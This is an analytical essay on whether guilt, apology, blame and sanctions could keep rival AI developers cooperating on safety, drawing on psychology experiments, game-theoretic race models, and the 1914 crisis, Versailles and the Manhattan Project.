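Guilty people don't necessarily make amends at their own expense. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments in which guilt made people more generous to the victim, but at the expense of others present. For example, a guilty person might spend more on the friend he let down and less on his other friends, while keeping as much for himself as before.

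Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla asked whether the same is true of groups. In their first experiment, 140 Poles read about discrimination against refugees in Poland. They then divided an imaginary €1 million between the refugees who had suffered, a fund for Poland's own future obligations, and global institutions that help refugees. Some believed the money came from the Polish government, and others believed it came from the European Union. A second experiment repeated the task with 129 Polish students. In the third, the experiment about the Dominican Republic, the money came from either the United States or the United Nations. Some participants in the second and third experiments had read a text that did not blame their country.

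| Share of the money given to the harmed group | Own country pays | Third party pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Poland, first experiment** | 24% | 36% |
| **Poland, second experiment** | 29% | 42% |
| **United States** | 26% | 31% |

The American results also suggest that responsibility has little effect when one's own country has to pay. When the United States was paying, participants who had read about the American interventions gave the Dominican Republic 26.7%, and those who had not gave 26.4%, even though reading about the interventions had raised guilt considerably. When the United Nations was paying, those who had read about the interventions gave 34.2%. This suggests that responsibility matters more when a third party pays, but the statistical test did not confirm it.

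If AI developers react similarly, guilt could lead them to support measures that burden others. Cedar might campaign for a taxpayer-funded scheme to help the victims, and its engineers might sincerely favour a slowdown that mostly held back Alder. The scheme would still help the victims, but Alder would hardly see the slowdown as cooperation.

Guilt's effects may last longer than those of shame. *Nuestra culpa* (Zagefka, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reports surveys of non-Indigenous Chileans about the treatment of the Mapuche, the country's largest Indigenous group. In one study, about 120 people answered twice, eight weeks apart. In another, 247 people took part, and 137 of them answered again six months later. In both, people who felt more guilt at the start were more supportive of reparation later. Those who felt more shame were more supportive at the time, but their shame did not directly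 predict their later support.

A third study, of 193 people, suggests why. A wish to improve the group's reputation explained the link between shame and support for reparation. People who support reparation for this reason may lose interest once outsiders stop paying attention. In the six-month study, guilt also had a stronger effect on people who felt little shame. All these studies measured attitudes, and nobody in them had to pay anything.

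Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla found a larger role for shame. Their participants felt more shame than guilt in all three experiments, and in the first, shame was more strongly related to how much they gave the victims. Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla questioned people only once, so their results do not contradict the Chilean ones. In the American experiment, guilt and shame scores were also so closely correlated (0.87) that one cannot tell which emotion was responsible for the relation with giving.

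An official apology may make a group's loyal members more willing to pay compensation for its wrongs. Doosje and colleagues divided 437 Dutch students into three groups. One read that the Dutch government and queen had repeatedly apologised to Indonesia since the colonial period, one read that they had repeatedly offered money, and one read neither. Among students who read neither, those more attached to the Netherlands were clearly less willing to pay compensation (a coefficient of −0.32). Among those who read about the apologies, this difference almost disappeared (−0.05). The more attached students in that group also felt guiltier than the less attached ones, perhaps because a wrong is harder to deny once one's own leaders have admitted it.

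An admission by Cedar's directors might therefore do more than any outside report to change the minds of its loyal staff. But a company's lawyers would usually advise against an admission, since victims could use it in court. The Dutch students' leaders didn't face that risk when they apologised for what earlier generations had done.

Victims do not always accept what a guilty group offers. Shore and colleagues cite research showing that apologies between groups have limited effect, though expressing emotion can make them more effective. Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla review earlier studies suggesting that victims' groups are more satisfied with expressions of shame than of guilt. A group that says it is ashamed concedes more, because it admits that something is wrong with the group itself.

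Victims also judge whether the emotion is sincere. Shore and Parkinson, in *Interpersonal effects of strategic and spontaneous guilt communication in trust games*, found that expressing guilt after breaking another player's trust reduced the damage to the relationship. The benefit was smaller if the other player suspected the guilt was strategic. An AI company that expressed remorse shortly before selling shares or facing a vote on regulation would invite this suspicion.

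### What blame does

People can treat a victim better after being blamed without feeling guiltier. In another experiment with the lottery tickets, Shore and colleagues had a member of the cheated team send a short message to the participant's teammate, who had kept everything. Participants returned 6.2 tickets if the message expressed anger, 4.1 if it expressed disappointment, and 3.7 if there was no message. The angry message made participants less proud of what their team had won but no guiltier, and the less proud they were, the more they returned.

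Only 67 people's results were usable, and the difference between anger and silence fell slightly short of significance in a direct comparison (*p* = 0.06). An angry victim can also be threatening, and people may pay to avoid trouble. Still, the experiment gives us reason not to assume that blame must produce remorse to be useful. Regulators may be able to get Cedar to compensate victims even if its directors feel no remorse.

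Blame can backfire when it comes from an outsider. Shore and colleagues describe bargaining experiments by Lelieveld and colleagues in which people heard that the recipient of their offer was disappointed. They felt more guilt and offered more if the recipient belonged to their own group, but felt less guilt and offered less if the recipient was an outsider. This is consistent with how the Dutch students responded when they doubted the American historians. A rival AI company would probably be an even less persuasive accuser than a foreign historian, because it could win Cedar's customers by making the accusation.

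Besides denial, people may respond with retaliation or withdrawal. Economic experiments suggest that guilt or shame can restrain people who want to hit back after being punished. Without either emotion, punishment may start a feud. In the research that Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla review, people who feel ashamed often avoid the situation instead of repairing it, though this may depend on whether they see anything effective to do. A company could withdraw by refusing to meet the victims, closing its research to outsiders or leaving a joint safety body. The last two would make a new agreement harder to verify.

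*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results and found that, on average, people behave slightly better when others can observe them, with a correlation of 0.14. But in the 20-country experiment, publishing people's choices online made almost no difference, even to those prone to shame. In her summary of that work, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho points out that the observers were anonymous strangers. She expects a stronger effect from observers who can remember a person's reputation and act on it.

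AI companies have observers of that kind, including regulators, investors and the researchers they want to hire. Exposure might therefore influence the companies more than it did the people in the experiment, though nobody has tested this. Any effect would depend on outsiders continuing to watch.

One can appeal to people's pride instead of making them feel guilty. The review *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* describes effects of guilt ranging from repair to backlash. Appealing to pride avoids the threat that makes loyal group members reject an accusation, but the effect depends on what people are proud of. Shore and colleagues cite evidence that pride makes people more likely to repeat an action and to see it as legitimate. In a study by Maitner and colleagues, people who felt satisfied with their country's past aggression were more likely to support further aggression, while those who felt guilty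 about it were less likely to.

Engineers who are proud of a careful testing programme may fight to keep it, but those who are proud of having released their system first may fight just as hard to do it again. After a disaster, an appeal to pride would therefore help only if it praised restraint the company had actually shown, or at least offered a safer goal. The trust game gives no evidence that simply making people feel better about the past would help. Participants whose teammate was pleased with her selfish choice returned 3.3 tickets, which was not significantly different from the number returned when she showed no emotion.

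These findings suggest that people are most likely to make amends when the blame comes from their own side, or from victims whose anger they cannot ignore, and when making amends doesn't demand more than they are willing to give. Denial and withdrawal are more likely if outsiders condemn the whole group, as many Germans thought the Treaty of Versailles did, or if nothing the group does could make up for the harm. The evidence about who does the blaming is fairly direct, but the effect of whether amends are possible is less certain because no experiment described here varied it.

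### When the rival is not the victim

The participants in most of this research are students or ordinary citizens, and the harmed group is clearly separate from their own. But in the example of the five developers, the victims are 100 million people from every country, probably including employees of all five companies and their families. Cedar may owe the survivors something, but it doesn't owe Alder less competition. People feel guilt mostly toward those they harmed, so Cedar's engineers could feel terrible, help the survivors generously and still compete with Alder as hard as before.

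A joint slowdown could still count as repair, because it would protect the survivors from another disaster, but the engineers would have to see it that way, and research on the environment suggests they might not. In two studies by Harth and colleagues that Tang and colleagues include, people who felt guiltier about environmental damage their group had done were more willing to repair it, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.60. The correlations between guilt and environmental protection were 0.17 and −0.21. The samples were small (67 and 81 people), but the studies are still relevant because environmental damage is one of the few subjects in this research where people's actions also harm themselves.

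In a more hopeful example, Ferguson and Branscombe (2010) found that collective guilt helped to explain how people's beliefs about global warming affected their willingness to reduce it. Reducing emissions is much like slowing an AI race, since both prevent future harm to everyone. But the experiment had only 74 participants, and they could cut emissions without losing a contest to someone who didn't.

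AI developers would also be guilty of something they had done themselves, whereas the Dutch students had not colonised Indonesia and the Americans had not invaded the Dominican Republic. Personal involvement might make the guilt stronger, and the experiments on individual guilt suggest that such guilt can change behaviour. But personal involvement might also make denial more tempting, because a director who admitted fault could lose a career, a fortune or a lawsuit.

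Which group people identify with also matters. An engineer who thinks of herself mainly as a member of Cedar may feel guilty if Cedar's system caused the disaster and relieved if Birch's did. If she thought of herself as one of the people who built this technology, she would feel guilty in both cases. Doosje and colleagues mention an argument by McGarty and Bliuc that guilt among white Australians may depend more on particular subgroups than on the nation. By analogy, an industry-wide identity might promote cooperation between companies more than loyalty to any one of them would, but nobody seems to have measured such an identity among AI developers.

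Guilt could make the companies less cooperative if the people who felt it most resigned. Those who stayed, who had felt the least need for an agreement, would then negotiate the next one. Experiments cannot detect this effect if participants cannot leave their group.

Finally, one developer's guilt may not be enough, because in a stag hunt its rivals also have to trust it before they hold back. If remorse changed Cedar's plans but Cedar kept this private, its rivals' estimate of *p* would not change, and they would keep racing. If Cedar expressed its remorse publicly, they would have to decide whether to believe a competitor that gains when they slow down. A sacrifice they could verify, such as paying the victims from its own funds or being the first to let inspectors in, would be more convincing than a statement of guilt.

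## When can guilt keep rivals cooperating over time?

A developer that felt guilty after one disaster might still join the next race. Guilt would prevent this only if it influenced each new decision, even while some rivals felt none. Game theorists have studied when this can happen by treating guilt as a loss that players weigh against their other gains and losses.

### Letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, start from the idea that people dislike leaving others with less than those others expected. Economists call this guilt aversion. For a player with one partner, the formula is

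*u* = *m* − θ*L*

where *m* is what the player earns, *L* is how far the player's choice leaves the partner below what the partner expected, and θ is the player's sensitivity to guilt. If θ is 0.5, disappointing a partner by $10 feels as bad as losing $5. A shortfall that the player could not have avoided doesn't count.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested the idea with a game between two strangers, A and B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A goes in, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it shows a one. Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A goes in and gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one.

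If B thinks A expected a roll with probability τ, then B thinks A expected 10τ dollars, and B's guilt from not rolling is equivalent to losing 10θτ dollars. B should roll if that is more than $4. When θ is 0.5, B should roll only if B thinks A was more than 80% confident of a roll. A promise to roll could therefore make B more trustworthy, because it raises A's expectations.

Among 45 pairs who could not communicate, 20% cooperated, meaning that A went in and B rolled. Among 42 pairs in which B could first write A a message, 50% cooperated. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, 8% cooperated without communication and 31% did when B could write to A. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

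Across both versions, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. People who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a promise. Comparing pairs with and without messages avoids this problem.

After choosing, the Bs guessed how confident the As had been. In the $5 version with messages, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. This fits guilt aversion, but people who intend to cooperate may assume that others expect it of them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, ran an experiment to separate the two explanations and concluded that expectations cannot account for the effect of promises. People seem to prefer keeping their word for its own sake.

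Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, report further results that mainly support guilt aversion. They also found that players who could send only a ready-made promise behaved much like players who could not communicate. Concern about outside observers is unlikely to explain the original result, because a double-blind repetition described in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* produced data statistically indistinguishable from the original data.

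The dispute matters for agreements between AI companies, if these results apply to them at all. If Vanberg is right, a signed promise to slow down would give a company's leaders some motive to keep it even if rivals expected them to break it. If guilt aversion is the better explanation, the leaders could avoid the guilt by lowering expectations first. For example, they could announce that their company will race whenever it lacks a lead, so that nobody is disappointed when it does.

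### Guilt in the race

The prisoner's dilemma from the treaty model of Abraham and colleagues shows how guilt could affect a race, though the numbers are only illustrative. When a country that races feels guilty, its payoff falls by *g*. It may feel guilty only towards a rival that held back, or whatever the rival did.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 6 | 3 |
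| **Race without guilt** | 7 | 5 |
| **Race, with guilt only towards a restrained rival** | 7 − *g* | 5 |
| **Race, with guilt in any case** | 7 − *g* | 5 − *g* |

If both countries feel guilty only towards a restrained rival, a *g* above 1 turns the game into a stag hunt. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least

2/(*g* + 1)

At *g* = 2 that is two thirds, and at *g* = 3 it is one half. If the countries feel guilty about racing whether or not the rival races, *g* works like the anticipated guilt *c* in the first prisoner's dilemma, and a value above 2 again makes restraint best whatever the rival does. Below 2, the countries need less trust in each other than when guilt depends on what the rival does. At *g* = 1.5, each needs to be 50% sure that the other will show restraint, instead of 80%.

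Guilt aversion is closer to the kind of guilt that depends on the rival, but it also depends on what the rival expected. A restrained rival that is certain the other country will show restraint too expects 6 points, but gets 3 if that country races. Racing gains the country 1 point and lets the rival down by 3, so a θ above one third is enough to prevent it. A rival that thinks restraint and racing equally likely expects only 4.5 points. The let-down is then 1.5, and θ must be above two thirds.

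If both countries expect a race, neither lets the other down by racing, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however sensitive they are to guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that the same holds for the equilibria of any game in which players choose simultaneously and chance plays no part. They also prove that, without chance, an outcome such as mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium too if the players are sensitive enough to guilt. Guilt aversion can therefore make an agreement stable, but it doesn't help rivals who already expect each other to race.

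When outcomes depend on chance, guilt-averse people can be more cautious than their victims would want. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann chooses between giving Bob $5 for certain and a gamble that gives him $12 or nothing with equal probability. If Bob expects her to gamble, he expects $6. The gamble leaves him $6 short half the time, or $3 on average, while the safe choice leaves him $1 short. If Ann has nothing of her own at stake, guilt makes her choose the safe option, even though the gamble would give Bob more on average. Developers who felt this way towards the public might refuse to gamble on AI even if they thought the odds were favourable.

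Some people mind being blamed more than they mind causing harm. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and Cleo sees only that her money is gone. A θ above 1 deters a thief who cares about the harm. But Cleo must divide her suspicion between two people, so at least one of them can steal and bear no more than half the blame. Deterring that person takes a θ of at least 2, or at least 5 with five suspects. Investigators who could trace an AI disaster to a particular company would therefore strengthen guilt over being blamed.

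### When the rival feels nothing

A country that feels guilty about racing whatever its rival does is open to exploitation. If *g* is 3 for one country and zero for the other, the first always holds back and gets 3, while the second races and gets 7. If the first country felt guilty only about racing against a rival that held back, it would avoid exploitation by racing too, and both would get 5.

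Guilt might disappear under such competition. Researchers can study this using evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread. The method can represent companies copying a competitor's practices as well as biological inheritance.

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) simulates players who meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma for Ω rounds. A player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the other player *b*. A player who defects and feels guilty loses γ, through an apology or self-punishment that benefits nobody else. Some players, called "repentant" here, defect once, lose γ, and then cooperate. "Unrepentant" players lose γ after every defection but never stop defecting. Others feel no guilt, and either always defect or always cooperate.

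When players felt guilty about every defection, whatever the other player did, guiltless defectors took over at any value of γ. A repentant player who met one suffered a guilt penalty in the first round and was exploited in every later round.

The outcome changed when players felt guilty only if the other had cooperated or had also shown guilt. Repentant players then went on defecting against the guiltless, but cooperated with one another. In a population divided equally between repentant players and either kind of defector, the repentant ones earn more if

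*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

With *c* = 1, *b* = 2 and ten rounds, the guilt penalty γ must be between 1 and 9. If it is only 0.5, an unrepentant player who meets a repentant one gains 18 and loses just 5 to guilt. An AI company could do the same by apologising after every shortcut and then taking the next one. The upper limit is 9 because two repentant players each lose γ once and then gain 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. In the simulations, repentance was the most common strategy over a narrower range, from about 1 to 1.5, or from 1 to 5 when *b* was 4.

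Guilt lowers a player's payoff, and the player needs enough rounds to make up the loss. With three rounds the upper limit falls to 2, and with two rounds no value of γ works. If AGI were only a round or two away, guilt would therefore have as little effect as the threat of retaliation. The model also leaves out players who cooperate until just before the end and then cheat, which is one of the main worries about an agreement on AGI.

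Finding out whether a rival feels guilty takes effort. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, represent this effort as a deduction from the payoff of players who check. Players who feel guilty without checking avoid the deduction, so they become more common among those who check. Guiltless defectors can then exploit them and spread, until players who check displace the defectors and the cycle begins again. If any player can meet any other, guilt survives only when the deduction is small. Embedded evaluators who reported how a company had responded to its own failures would reduce the effort its rivals need to check.

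Guilt did better when each player met only a few neighbours. On a square grid with *b* = 2, where checking reduced payoffs only slightly, guilt that depended on the other player dominated when feeling guilty lowered a player's payoff by about 1 to 8. Players prone to guilt formed clusters, which protected them from defectors. Even those who felt guilty without checking sometimes survived in clusters, especially in networks where a few players had many connections.

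Careful AI companies might form a similar cluster by sharing research only with one another. But a defector in these models harms only its neighbours, while a reckless AI developer outside the cluster could cause a disaster that also killed people inside it.

### Apologies that cost something

Some breaches of an agreement will be accidents. In the agreement modelled by Abraham and colleagues, a single breach makes both countries race permanently. If each country had a 1% chance of breaking it by mistake in each round, about a third of such agreements would collapse within 20 rounds. An apology could prevent this, but a country that intended to cheat again could also apologise.

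*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models how guilt can sustain cooperation between players who meet repeatedly. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Players do the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time, and a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average. Guilt-prone players apologise if they defect by mistake and forgive partners who apologise, but never again cooperate with a partner who defects without apologising. Fakers defect in every round and apologise each time.

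An apology that lowers the apologiser's payoff can separate guilt-prone players from fakers, even if both lose the same amount. The guilt-prone player regains a long period of cooperation, while the faker gains only one more chance to cheat before having to apologise again. Among the losses that Rosenstock and O'Connor tried, 0.4 made guilt most likely to spread when fakers convinced their partners 95% of the time, and 0.2 did when fakers convinced them 90% of the time. If partners were better than that at recognising fakers, these losses only made guilt less likely to spread, because they burdened honest players for little benefit.

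Universal defection is always stable in this model, so a few guilt-prone players could not establish themselves among defectors. Anger can also threaten existing cooperation. Skatova, Spence and colleagues (2017), in *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, found that anger damaged cooperation in a repeated game about sharing electricity.

The most useful apology after a breach of an AI agreement would therefore require enough sacrifice to deter an insincere company, but not so much that an honest one would rather leave the agreement. Better inspections would reduce the sacrifice needed, since rivals could check whether the company had changed.

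### Sanctions and commitments

A fine changes the race payoffs in the same way guilt does, and it also restrains leaders who feel no guilt. But a fine works only if someone can detect a breach and collect the money, whereas guilt can restrain people even when a breach would go undetected.

Several evolutionary models, beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019), apply sanctions to an AI race. Two teams develop AI over many rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that ignores safety precautions saves their cost and moves *s* times as fast, but it may lose all its gains in a disaster.

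*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes three possible outcomes of a short race. They depend on the risk of disaster and on *s*, the speed of a team that skips precautions relative to one that takes them. If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe behaviour spreads without any help. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves the teams better off than safe behaviour would. Between those values, unsafe behaviour spreads although the teams would all do better by being safe. When skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, this middle range runs from a risk of 33% to 78%.

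*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) explores how sanctions and rewards can change the outcome. But punishing every unsafe choice also suppresses risks that are worth taking in the model, and regulators may not know how large the risk is. Han and colleagues therefore let teams make safety pledges to each other. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks one can be punished. Either the other team or an outside institution can impose the punishment, which slows the offending team down. In the middle range, these pledges produced significantly more safe development than punishment alone. They also left teams free to take risks when the danger was low.

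The race payoffs show why a pledge of this kind can succeed where guilt fails. Suppose breaking the pledge lowers a country's payoff by more than 2. A country that signs gets 6 if its rival signs too. If the rival refuses, the pledge has no effect, so both countries race and each gets 5, as it would have without the pledge. Neither has to trust the other before signing, whereas a country restrained only by guilt has to guess what its rival will do.

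Han and colleagues' argument against wider sanctions is much weaker for transformative AI. In their model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk. If it also killed bystanders, few of the risks that look worthwhile in the model would still be worthwhile, and a developer that refused to sign could endanger everyone without facing any penalty. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that teams with very unequal numbers of connections need less regulation, but a single reckless team would still be a danger.

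### Can an organisation have anything like guilt?

The players in all these models are single agents, so applying the results to a company is an inference. A company would need to suffer some loss from its own wrongdoing without an outsider imposing it. The loss would have to be larger than the gain from racing and visible to rivals. Staff departures, internal rules and costly repair each meet some of these conditions.

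Engineers who feel guilty can resign, and their employer then loses skills it needs for the race. Its leaders might hold back to avoid this even if they felt no guilt themselves. Rivals can also see when well-known researchers leave. But each departure weakens the threat of further resignations, because the people who feel least guilty stay. If the engineers join a competitor that is also racing, their departure may change who wins without slowing anyone down.

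An internal rule can impose a penalty automatically, for example by requiring a pause after a serious safety failure. It can also copy the most successful kind of guilt in the evolutionary models by requiring restraint only towards rivals that also show restraint. But the people a rule restrains can usually change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A rule would work more like guilt if changing it required the consent of someone with no stake in the race.

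Costly repair resembles the apologies in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, and it works best if it takes away what the company gained. Suppose a company skips some tests and releases a model six weeks early. A payment to victims might help them a great deal but still be small beside the profit from those six weeks, so the company could afford to skip tests again. Delaying its next model by six weeks would instead give up the time it had gained. Its rivals could see the later release date, though they might also use the delay to get ahead.

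## What did participants in earlier races do with their responsibility?

In most experiments on guilt, the worst harm anyone does is keep another player's money or lottery tickets. Two twentieth-century races ended in mass death, and the participants then had to decide what they owed. The European powers went to war in 1914 after years of arming against one another, and the victors wrote Germany's responsibility into the peace treaty. Scientists in the United States built an atomic bomb because many of them feared Germany would build one first. After Hiroshima, some of them campaigned to put the weapon under international control.

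### Why it paid to move early in 1914

By 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had formed one alliance, and France, Russia and Britain had formed a looser one, the Entente. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if this led to war with Russia, which historians call the "blank cheque". Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and France was Russia's ally, so a local war could now draw in most of the continent. But the historian Annika Mombauer, in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, points out that the same powers had settled several earlier crises peacefully, and that some historians think the alliances usually restrained them.

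Military timetables put a country that delayed at a disadvantage. To mobilise, a country had to call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by rail. The German general staff expected to fight France and Russia at once. According to *The First World War*, a history of Austria-Hungary's part in the conflict, the staff planned to attack France first, through Belgium, while only slowing the Russians down. Germany had to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it lost time every day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not. French planners wanted to be able to invade before Germany had assembled its reserves. A general who suspected a rival of mobilising therefore had reason to mobilise too, even if he would have preferred that nobody did.

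Russia began preparations on 26 July and ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. Its ministers insisted that war could still be avoided, since their troops could wait behind the border. The German plan, however, went straight from mobilisation to invasion. For this reason, the Italian writer Luigi Albertini gave the German planners "final, definite responsibility", as Mulligan (2016) reports in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. Albertini also criticised the Russian foreign minister for misunderstanding the mobilisation plans.

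Germany had another reason to fight soon, which did not depend on what Russia did that week. Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways, and German generals thought they could defeat it in 1914 but not a few years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a war is worth 1 to Germany, losing one is worth −3 and peace is worth 0. If Germany has a 60% chance of winning now and a 40% chance later, war now is worth −0.6 on average and war later −1.4. Peace is better than either, but attacking now is the better choice for Germany if it thinks a later war is more than 43% likely. Mombauer writes that all the great powers feared that a major war was inevitable, and in this example Germany should attack at once if it is sure of that. Trusting Russia's present intentions would not have helped much, because nobody could promise what a stronger Russia would do in 1917. AI developers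 reason the same way if they think somebody is certain to build dangerous AI and that their own lead is shrinking.

Governments also had a reason to wait, because each wanted to look like the victim. Mulligan explains that in the last days of the crisis they gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike so that they could call the war defensive. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border. German leaders could win over socialists and trade unions because Russia had mobilised first. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum designed to be refused, instead of simply attacking. Fear of blame changed how these governments went to war but did not stop them. An AI company that feared blame might similarly wait for a rival to release a dangerous system, then describe its own release as forced.

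### Was it a war nobody wanted?

The First World War would have been a coordination failure if every government had preferred peace. But in the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had planned an aggressive war since December 1912, hoping to escape political troubles at home and self-inflicted isolation abroad. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility much more widely, with a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character". Clark criticises Russia's early mobilisation and the French president's attempts to discredit the case against Serbia. He also thinks that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, cared more about keeping the Entente together than about settling the crisis. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) is harder on Vienna and Berlin, but Otte agrees with Clark that no single country bears most of the responsibility.

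The evidence from Vienna makes it hard to believe that everyone stumbled into war. On 7 July almost all of Austria-Hungary's leading ministers agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. They later told their envoy to break off relations however Serbia replied. Serbia accepted nearly all the demands, and even the German Kaiser thought the reason for war had gone, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Mombauer concludes that most leaders in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but knowingly risked one, while Grey kept proposing mediation. In her view, all the governments shared responsibility, but not equally.

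If she is right, 1914 was closer to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues than to a stag hunt. In that model, teams risk a disaster that none of them wants. Austria-Hungary precipitated the war, and Germany's promise made its choice possible. More trust between the powers might not have kept the peace, because Austria-Hungary wanted to fight Serbia even if nobody else mobilised.

### Article 231

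In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), Germany accepted "the responsibility of Germany and her allies for causing all the loss and damage" that the Allies had suffered in a war brought on by the aggression of Germany and its partners. The article does not use the word "guilt". The American delegation, including the lawyer John Foster Dulles, wrote it mainly to establish liability, so that reparations would have a basis in law as well as in victory. The next article required Germany to pay only for civilian damage, because the Allies knew it could not pay for everything.

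Germans read the article as a moral verdict. Their foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, called it the "war guilt clause", and Mulligan argues that he turned a question of legal and political responsibility into one of national honour. The German government's translation reinforced this reading, because in it Germany confessed that it and its allies were "authors of the war". The Allies had also shut Germany out of the negotiations, threatened to resume fighting if it didn't sign, and placed the article just after those on war crimes trials. Austria and Hungary accepted almost identical clauses with little protest, so the wording alone cannot explain the German reaction.

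German officials hoped that if they could refute the charge, the case for reparations would collapse, and perhaps the whole treaty with it. The Foreign Office set up a section to do this and paid for journals and lecture tours. It also published more than forty volumes of documents, but the editors left out some of the Kaiser's most revealing remarks and falsified other papers. The government also interfered more and more in a thirteen-year parliamentary inquiry to prevent an admission of guilt.

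The leaders of the new German republic had not started the First World War and could have blamed the Kaiser's regime for it. The historian Klaus Schwabe thinks their refusal to do so undermined their claim to represent a new Germany. But admitting Germany's responsibility would have strengthened the Allies' demand for money.

Historians disagree about how much the clause damaged later cooperation. Elazar Barkan argues that resentment at the forced admission contributed to the rise of fascism, and Hitler made war guilt a major theme of his career. Most historians do not think the clause or the treaty caused Nazism, and they give more weight to the Great Depression. Germans also resented the reparations and the loss of territory, so nobody can isolate the clause's effect.

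Germany cooperated with its former enemies while the war guilt clause was in force. It signed the Locarno treaties in 1925, which guaranteed its borders with France and Belgium, and joined the League of Nations in 1926, without accepting guilt. The clause probably made this cooperation more fragile, because it gave opponents of cooperation a lasting grievance.

The accusation of German war guilt also troubled the accusers. Mulligan links British historians' retreat from it to Germany's return to the international community and to appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler in the 1930s. If unease about Versailles contributed to appeasement, guilt made Britain more accommodating towards a government that felt none. The guilt-prone players in the evolutionary models have the same weakness when they feel guilty whatever their opponent does.

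Many Germans eventually accepted a large share of responsibility. Fischer's books provoked a bitter dispute, but by the 1970s his view had become the orthodox one. From the experiments on national guilt, we would expect Germans to have been less defensive than in 1919, because the accuser was now a German and no reparations depended on the answer. France and West Germany did not have to agree about guilt before they cooperated. They had already begun to cooperate closely in the early 1950s, when a joint commission of historians was still recommending textbooks that did not single out Germany.

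### Why the scientists stayed

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, so that Hitler would not get one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his recollection that he never imagined using the bomb, "not even against the Germans". Germany's programme did not get far, but the Allies learned this late.

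In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that he then had no reason to be at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

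Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's opinion, these groups were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this forty years later, and as the man who had left, he may have judged those who stayed too harshly. None of these reasons depended on the threat of a German bomb, which helps to explain why the work continued after its original purpose was gone.

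Rotblat's departure was also unlikely to start the kind of spiral of resignations Glover described. Security officers had compiled a false dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn from his example. A confidentiality agreement could have the same effect when an AI researcher resigns.

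### Warnings before the bomb and remorse after it

Other scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck sent the secretary of war a report written largely by Eugene Rabinowitch. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan could set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. In July Leo Szilard, who was also on the committee, and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender and had refused them.

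The government kept the Franck Report secret for years, and the petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. CERN Courier notes that Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had influence with senior officials and advised immediate military use of the bomb. The protests came mainly from Chicago, where scientists had mostly finished their part of the work. These scientists protested before the bomb was used, so they were acting on anticipated responsibility rather than remorse.

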